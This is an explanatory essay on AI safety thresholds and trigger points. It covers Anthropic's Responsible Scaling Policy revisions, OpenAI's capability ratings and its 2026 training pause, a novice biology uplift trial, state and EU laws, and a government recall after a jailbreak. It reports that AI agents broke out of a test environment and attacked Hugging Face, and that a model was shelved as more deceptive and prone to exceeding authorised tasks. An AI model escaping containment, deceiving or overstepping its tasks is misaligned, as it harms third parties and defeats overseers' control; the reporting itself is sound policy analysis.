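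The classifiers needed moderate extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on the policy, says the demands on staff time were a bigger burden. Teams across the company had to run the classifiers, handle complaints and exemption requests, and make sure that partners selling the models applied the same rules. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without the policy, but he is unsure that it was worth the effort. He also worries that focusing on the theft of model weights drew attention away from more routine security.

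The decision still looks right. The possible harm was a biological attack, while the safeguards were manageable and easy to remove, so fairly weak evidence was enough to justify them. Anthropic had said it might relax the protections if it concluded Opus 4 was below the threshold. Instead it has kept improving them, and newer models have made it largely irrelevant whether Opus 4 reached the threshold.

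The timing of another change looks worse. On May 14, shortly before it had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the standard had to stop. The company called this a minor revision, and Karnofsky argues that stopping such people would have been unrealistic in the time available. That may be true, but trigger points are supposed to prevent a company from deciding what counts as adequate when it has a model almost ready to sell.

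### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. On July 17, 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer, and for the first time it treated a product as having High capability in biology and chemistry. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month earlier, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, it had warned that such ratings rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon.

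According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, ChatGPT Agent got four out of ten questions right on a difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. But ten questions are too few to prove much. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, the agent's results on tests of dangerous capabilities were similar to o3's overall. If so, the new rating reflected OpenAI's growing caution as much as any change in the model.

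The rating also changed what outsiders needed to check. Until then, OpenAI could argue that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, but afterward, as the LessWrong post points out, the company was relying on its safeguards. Testing what a model knows about biology cannot show whether those safeguards work, so somebody has to try to get past them.

The precaution soon became routine. In the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI gives the reasoning version of that model the same rating for the same reason. By the *GPT-5.6 August update* in 2026, OpenAI was treating both models it was adding to ChatGPT as High in hacking as well as in biology. A trigger that fires for every new model no longer helps tell the models apart, although the safeguards it started are still useful.

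### The zone of ambiguity

Both companies were in what Anthropic, by February 2026, called the "zone of ambiguity", the range in which tests show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high, either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends.

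The same thing was happening with AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an early threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This is a good way to handle an ambiguous result. Writing a report takes little work, so the company could start before settling whether a model had crossed the threshold.

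Anthropic added safeguards despite ambiguous evidence, but it had a weak case for asking anyone else to add them, since a law for a whole industry needs stronger evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that the evidence suggests a 20% chance that a model gives novices serious help. Anthropic should add its own safeguards if they are worthwhile at any chance above 5%, while legislators should wait if an industry-wide law would be worthwhile only above 40%. The company and the legislators could therefore respond differently without either misreading the evidence.

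Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single threshold could come early enough for companies to prevent serious risk, yet late enough for the evidence to persuade the world. A policy with a low threshold for the company's own safeguards and a higher one for calls to legislate would have avoided some of the disappointment, but it might not have produced any laws. Anthropic also blames a shift in American politics towards competitiveness and economic growth, which better test results would not necessarily have changed.

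### What 153 novices could show

In the summer of 2025, researchers ran the kind of trial that Karnofsky had described as a harmless stand-in for the real danger, with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

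The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: the researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: average forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

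AI made no significant difference to the main result, and both groups did much worse than expected. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

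It is tempting to conclude that the precautions of 2025 were a false alarm, but so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A negative result was therefore 64% likely if AI doubled the odds and about 95% likely if AI made no difference. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at about 40%:

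0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40

The trial is better evidence against a larger effect. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so by the same calculation, a 50% prior probability of a tripling falls to about 22%.

The result is less informative about newer models. Participants used Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had activated ASL-3, along with OpenAI's o3 and others of that generation. GPT-5 arrived when the trial had only two weeks left. By the time Hong and colleagues published on February 18, 2026, Anthropic had already assessed Opus 4.6. They caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because later models make fewer mistakes and a real attacker might be better at using them. An attacker might also have much more time than the participants' 156 hours. But the trial made some things easier than they would be in reality, by supplying the laboratory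 and materials and splitting the work into separate, simplified tasks.

Researchers could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory ready and repeating the same tasks with each generation of models. But participants would not learn faster, so a company would still have to decide on safeguards before the results came in.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy on February 24, 2026. It gave three reasons: ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that no company could easily meet alone. As an example of the last, it cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made ASL-4 easy to meet by defining it loosely, but decided this would defeat the purpose.

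The company revised the policy four more times by July. The table compares the earlier policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the safeguards | What would keep the risk from Anthropic's models acceptably low, whatever competitors do | Anthropic's own plan for each threshold, alongside stronger recommendations for the whole industry |
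| What happens if the safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses development or release | Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk; it promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as having a clear lead |
| Goals for future safeguards | Higher safety levels, largely undefined | A public roadmap of goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable, and does not treat as hard commitments |
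| Regular account of the risk | Separate documents, such as a safeguards report in May 2025 | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |

Outsiders must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed information important for judging the risk. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, has also been able to ask for a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Another spring revision made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

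Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is now fairly precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). People with the right data could check the figure, but someone still has to judge how much of the change automation explains.

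In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its stock market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The new version of the policy can evidently still be triggered, although this no longer has to lead to a pause.

### Whether Anthropic loosened its promises when they began to matter

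Anthropic's policy changed substantially between versions 2.2 and 3.4. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One is that the company has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Other critics say that employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people made career decisions because of it. In their view, people expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, not to drop its promise to wait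 until they were in place.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it since early 2025, accepts some responsibility for the impression that the policy was binding. But he says the policy always allowed for revision, including if competitors did not make similar commitments, and that he never expected companies to pause alone. He thinks a public goal works best when it is difficult but achievable. Blocking attempts to get weapons advice from a model was such a goal, so people throughout the company worked on it. Nobody knew how to meet the higher standards, so staff had to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and ordinary gradual improvement.

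Karnofsky also says that the promise to pause put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds. If Anthropic declared that it had, the company would have to stop or slow down, with great harm to itself and little benefit to the public. He expected a lone pause to look alarmist to politicians and to encourage competitors. He does not think staff made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

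Karnofsky works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in this argument, but it is strong where a standard was impossible to meet. Staff who expect that reporting a danger will trigger an impossible demand have good reason not to find one. The argument is weaker as a reason to drop the pause altogether, because Anthropic could have reduced this pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The new policy moves towards outside review but does not require it until a very late stage.

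The timing also supports the critics, because Anthropic gave up the commitment when it had started to expect that it would have to keep it. Karnofsky says that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and that he saw no way to be ready by then without stopping or nearly stopping development, potentially for years.

Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and later used an escape clause. Under METR's 2023 proposal for such a clause, a company using it would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky doubts that anyone would have reacted, and he thinks a reasoned revision sets a better example than a last-minute exception. Still, by rewriting its policy, Anthropic avoided an embarrassing admission. Version 3.4 keeps part of the idea. If the company decides that the risk from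 AI across the industry is high but goes ahead partly because competitors would create the risk anyway, it has to explain this publicly. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Trust also have to approve the report.

There is some early evidence on whether public goals can replace hard commitments. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. It was only moderately confident of doing this by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it succeeded on October 6. This is encouraging, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

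Dario Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology questions very aggressively. thezvi agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Decisions like these are evidence about the people now in charge, whereas a commitment is supposed to hold even if those people leave or change their minds.

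### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI's policy still promised a halt at its highest threshold, Critical, and in August 2026 the company had to decide what that meant in practice. A model can qualify as Critical for hacking skill if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems on its own, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on them given only a broad goal. OpenAI spent a few days testing Astra, then an unreleased model, for this skill. On August 7, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

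OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. It suspended internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release. Its two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any part of AI development over safety.

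Astra work that met the new requirements could continue, so this was less than the complete halt that a reader of the policy might have expected. Pausing only the parts that lacked adequate security still seems sensible, because OpenAI's evidence at that stage was preliminary and inconclusive, and stopping everything would also have stopped work on making the model safer. OpenAI wrote that the new requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures.

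However, the threshold did not warn of the summer's most serious incident. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, as High rather than Critical, and Astra was not involved. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, although the incident had underlined the urgency. Before August, it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. The incident therefore exposed a gap in OpenAI's supervision that a capability threshold could not have revealed.

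In July, OpenAI's security alert came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. The 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts is meant to shorten that delay. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If the new system works as intended, the same behaviour should lead to a pause about an hour after it is detected.

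Putting the burden of proof on people who want to continue makes sense because staff can restart a training run after a needless pause. The rule depends on good monitoring, though, because an agent that avoids detection will never trigger it. It is also unsuited to deciding whether to sell a model, since a release takes much longer to assess and is harder to reverse.

According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole industry should agree on safety standards but that OpenAI was acting alone for now. In February, Karnofsky had doubted that such a policy would make any leading developer slow down significantly on its own. Two weeks is too short to prove him wrong, but the episode shows that a written threshold can interrupt training at a company with rivals close behind.

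### Delays outside the written thresholds

Two later delays did not depend on a capability threshold. On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, the month after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

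This decision concerned how the model behaved rather than what it could do, an important addition after a summer in which agents knowingly went beyond their tasks. OpenAI had announced in August that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but it gave no pass mark, so outsiders could not use the announcement to predict which model would fail.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next frontier model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the work moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic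 had raised its safety and security requirements for training the next generation and needed time to meet them.

It used the time to prepare more secure computing clusters and move more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considers typical of what AI is now finding across the industry. Amodei estimates that the best American models are roughly six to twelve months ahead of the best Chinese ones, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

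The delay supports Karnofsky's argument that a company can behave cautiously without having committed to do so. Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to slow down. But it set the higher standard itself and gave its reasons only when it announced the delay, so competitors and regulators still cannot tell what would make it wait next time. Amodei has called for legislation that would take some of these decisions away from companies.

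### Promises that nobody wrote down

Some critics think the companies should have stopped long before any of this. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short essay, argues that a cautious person in 2020 might well have said that developers should pause if an AI appeared to deceive people, only pretended to share their goals, broke out of containment in a toy example, or began to act as an agent. The essay argues that AI models have now done all of these things, or very nearly. It concludes that developers should pause, as if they had promised to, until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place.

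The objection has become stronger since July 2026, because the agents that reached Hugging Face broke out of a real test environment and attacked a real company. The objection also shows a weakness in letting companies revise their own thresholds. If people get used to each new capability and then raise the threshold a little, they may never reach it, even though each revision sounds reasonable.

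One reply is that nobody made these promises. A list for 2020 is easy to write when one already knows what happened by 2026, and a real list would probably have included some events that never occurred. But critics can make the same complaint about a real commitment, because Anthropic published a promise to pause in 2023 and withdrew it before the higher thresholds could test it.

A better reply is that some of the old warning signs were poor. Acting as an agent sounded alarming when no model could do it, but millions of people now use agents for ordinary work. A developer that had promised to stop at the first sign of agency would have been right to reconsider. The essay's answer is that a model needs restricting once it looks potentially dangerous, even if the danger isn't certain. That is a good argument for light restrictions such as monitoring and secure testing, but not for stopping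 all development.

The proposed pause also has no workable rule for ending it. Safety researchers disagree about which protections are adequate, and a few holdouts could keep it going indefinitely. Karnofsky's objection to promising to pause alone applies here too, although he thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances.

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after another escape in September, so it is not quite true that nobody stopped. But these were short interruptions at one company, far from the general pause the essay describes.

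Companies could still use the essay's method to check their own revisions. Before replacing a threshold, Anthropic or OpenAI could publish what the old one would have required for its current models and explain why it no longer thinks that necessary. A company that has learned the old test measured the wrong thing should be able to show the evidence, and outsiders would at least be able to see if the main reason for the change was that compliance had become expensive.

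## Trigger points in law and government

A company can rewrite its own trigger points, as Anthropic did, but not those set by law. Legal triggers are therefore more dependable, but also harder to fix if they are badly chosen. So far, American states have mostly passed laws that require developers to disclose information. In 2026, as the evidence of danger grew, some developers began asking for laws that could stop a model.

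### From a vetoed bill to reporting laws

SB 1047, the California bill that prompted the 2024 debate about evidence, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued violators.

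Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, largely because of its trigger. In his veto message, he wrote that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as expensive ones, so a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public a false sense of security. The bill also ignored where people used a model, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for trivial tasks. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

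Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, although both bills use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The two decisions can be reconciled because a crude trigger matters less when it creates only a duty to report. New York and the European Union also use computing power to decide which developers have duties.

| Law | Who it covers | What starts a further duty | What the authority may do |
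|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | A new model: publish a report on it. A "critical safety incident": tell the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025, in force from 2027) | Roughly the same companies | A safety incident: tell the state within 72 hours | Seek fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
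| The EU's AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models; above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes a "systemic risk" | Crossing that line: notify the European Commission within two weeks, then assess and reduce the risks. A serious incident: report it within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Demand information, test the model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

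The European threshold is ten times lower than the American one, and the Commission has far more power over companies above it. Neither state law lets officials block a release. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it promise to define tiers of risk in advance, with a safety margin, and to proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The companies still choose the tiers, but unlike with a purely voluntary policy, a regulator can ask whether they kept to them.

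Newsom's objection to SB 1047 still applies to all three laws, since a small company with a dangerous specialised model could fall below every threshold. Disclosure also depends on good faith. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. thezvi also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game.

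### When Amodei thought the evidence had changed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei defends starting with transparency. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but not what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic saw this happen with its own policy, where the least important requirements on a fixed list can take up 95% of the compliance effort. A company can correct such a list much faster than a legislature can, which is partly why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53, RAISE and a similar law in Illinois because disclosure would supply the evidence for more precise rules later.

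By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. Claude Mythos Preview had shown that an AI model's hacking skill could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He now wanted a law modelled on aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, the government could block or reverse the model's release, subject to protections against political favouritism. He added that the most powerful systems might later resemble nuclear material more than airplanes and need stricter rules, but he did not want governments to write those rules yet.

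This is close to the policy of requiring more evidence for more burdensome action, with computing power as only a first filter. But the evidence of June 2026 was much stronger for hacking than for the other dangers, and Amodei himself wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow". The evidence justified testing for all four dangers, since tests are much less burdensome than a ban and produce more evidence. There was less evidence to support the power to block a model on biological grounds.

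Amodei also announced the move from one stage to the next after it had happened. If Anthropic had said in 2024 which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to justify binding tests, legislators who doubted that any model would complete them could have agreed to a bill in advance. The bill would then have been ready when Mythos Preview appeared. The June essay also names no observation that would show AI had reached the next stage and become more like nuclear material.

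### Proposals for when to slow down

OpenAI asked for binding rules in September, after Astra had reached its highest threshold for hacking. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called for Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do, covering only the handful of companies at the frontier (Lehane, 2026). He also called for shared standards, eventually international ones, on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. It had previously declined to endorse some of the bills, and said the recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind.

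Lehane gives no level at which anyone should slow or stop, so OpenAI's support for a shared standard commits it to very little until someone writes that standard. His post is much more specific about incidents. He proposes that a developer should have to notify another organisation promptly in writing if a model under development or testing gets past that organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in closely fits this description, and the duty would apply even if nobody was hurt.

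On November 30, Amodei published five principles for legislation. Developers would assess a model's risks before training or internal use as well as before release. Official or licensed testers would examine it, and every frontier company would admit outside evaluators. The other two principles are the closest to trigger points:

- **Safety thresholds.** According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, a model that reached a set level of capability without matching gains in safety and security could not go on to further training or deployment. A qualified government agency would set the levels.
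- **A waiting period.** A significantly more capable model could not help build its successors for a time, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.

The threshold rule is an if-then commitment that a company could not revise by itself. The waiting period, by contrast, requires no evidence that the model is dangerous. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. Amodei says today's models cannot do this without people but may be able to soon. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day wait for itself and may increase it.

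A wait matters most if each model builds the next one faster. Suppose the first new model takes 180 days to build, the second 90, the third 45, and so on. Without a wait, the developer would get through any number of generations in less than 360 days:

180 + 90 + 45 + … = 360

If a developer has to wait 60 days before using each new model to work on the next, it can produce at most about six generations a year, however fast the models become. A 14-day wait allows up to 26. The figures are invented, and a real developer could keep working with its older model during the wait, so it would be slowed less than these limits suggest. Someone would also have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and which research counts as safety work.

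### Too little, too much or self-serving

Many critics think the November plan is too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says Anthropic's 14 days are so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He optimistically assumes that self-improvement, after it takes off, would need six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks even the longer wait is too short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

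Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to any case-by-case judgment of models. They argue that regulators do not know how to tell which model will be dangerous, so companies could continue to act dangerously with official approval. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

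Westover and Sheffield point out that a poor test can clear a dangerous model, which is the main weakness of any trigger point in an immature science. The permanent ban has the same weakness, though, because someone would have to test whether a model had surpassed human abilities. The temporary pause could avoid this problem by setting a limit on computing power, but that limit would stop harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

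Others think the plan goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei gives no thought to controlling the officials who would hold a kill switch over AI. He also expects that regulation suited to companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, repeats a complaint that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. If so, the draft would cover many developers far from the frontier, which would be tolerable for a reporting duty but hard to defend for a power to block models.

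Hot Air also objects that the law would bind only American companies. Amodei himself says the leading American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If each new generation of American models were delayed by 90 days, Chinese models were not, and nothing else changed, even a lead of that size would last only two to four generations. Amodei proposes to hold China back in other ways, mainly through tighter export controls on chips, so the plan depends on those controls working.

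Some critics say the plan serves Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but says the proposals in the September essay all benefit his company. He doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent if they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, because they will eventually apply for jobs there. He notes that bank supervision, Amodei's model, works because the government requires it and can impose heavy penalties. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check its delay, since the company set both the original training date and the new one.

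These are good reasons to put the rules into law, as Amodei now proposes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but makes a more damaging criticism of Anthropic. Bullock says the only federal bill the company has supported, a draft from October, did none of what the essay recommends. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Bullock suggests writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it in public.

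### Two models withdrawn without a published trigger

The US government acted on advanced AI without a public threshold on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order. According to Reddy (2026), in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a scheme under which developers could voluntarily submit unreleased models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing.

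Ten days later, at 5:21 in the afternoon, Anthropic received a government export-control directive barring every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models. Anthropic cut off access to both models for all its customers rather than try to sort them by nationality. The programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script to see when Fable would stop responding, recorded that it did so at 9:59 that evening (Willison, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

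The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) says that a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found one for Fable. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details. By Anthropic's account, the technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills.

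On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at about 100. Four days later the government lifted the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Neither side described any technical change to the models.

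### What a public threshold would have changed

A public threshold would have forced the government to decide beforehand what kind of jailbreak justifies a recall. If the rule had required a universal jailbreak, the models would have stayed on sale, by Anthropic's account. If the rule had covered any jailbreak that gave some help with hacking, the government could have withdrawn Fable, but it would also have had to withdraw competing models because, according to Anthropic, every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. This broader rule would have met strong opposition before anyone could use it.

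The better rule would probably have depended on whether the jailbroken model could do harm that models already on sale could not. The government's testers could have checked this, perhaps within days, by giving Fable and its competitors the same tasks. With a rule for lifting the recall, Anthropic would have known what to fix. Without these rules, another developer cannot learn from the episode how to avoid a recall or end one.

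Without a published rule, outsiders also could not tell whether the order was about safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that it had more to do with a long dispute between the administration and Anthropic over military uses of Claude. That may be wrong, but the government released nothing to refute it.

In the government's defense, it may have known more than it told Anthropic, and officials need to be able to act on a danger that isn't on any list. If the jailbreak had been as serious as they feared, weeks of testing with the model still on sale could have been disastrous. A hold of a few days on weak evidence would have been defensible, especially since customers could return afterwards, but a hold of nearly three weeks needed better evidence, or at least a public explanation. Publishing a threshold would not require publishing the jailbreak or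 the test questions.

The government does not seem to have learned this lesson. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finished its framework for advanced models in early August but declined to publish it. The framework is formally voluntary, and Just Security explains that a mandatory licence would need authority from Congress, but companies have complied. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, while saying that this should not become the long-term default. Its CEO, Sam Altman, approved of extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

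### The White House and the deadline for auditors

The administration that withdrew two models also opposes slowing AI down. Parekh recalls that several rival executives endorsed Amodei's September call for a slower pace within hours of hearing it, and that Washington then called it a hoax. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that Republicans in Congress have followed Trump's lead and done little to regulate AI. Democrats take control of both houses in January and may pass a bill, but the White House would probably not welcome it. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", in which the government intervenes in particular companies without clear rules.

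The White House has backed outside checks that companies accept voluntarily. In September it signed a set of commitments with leading AI companies, called the Accord on Super Intelligence. On December 3, according to Reuters, it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

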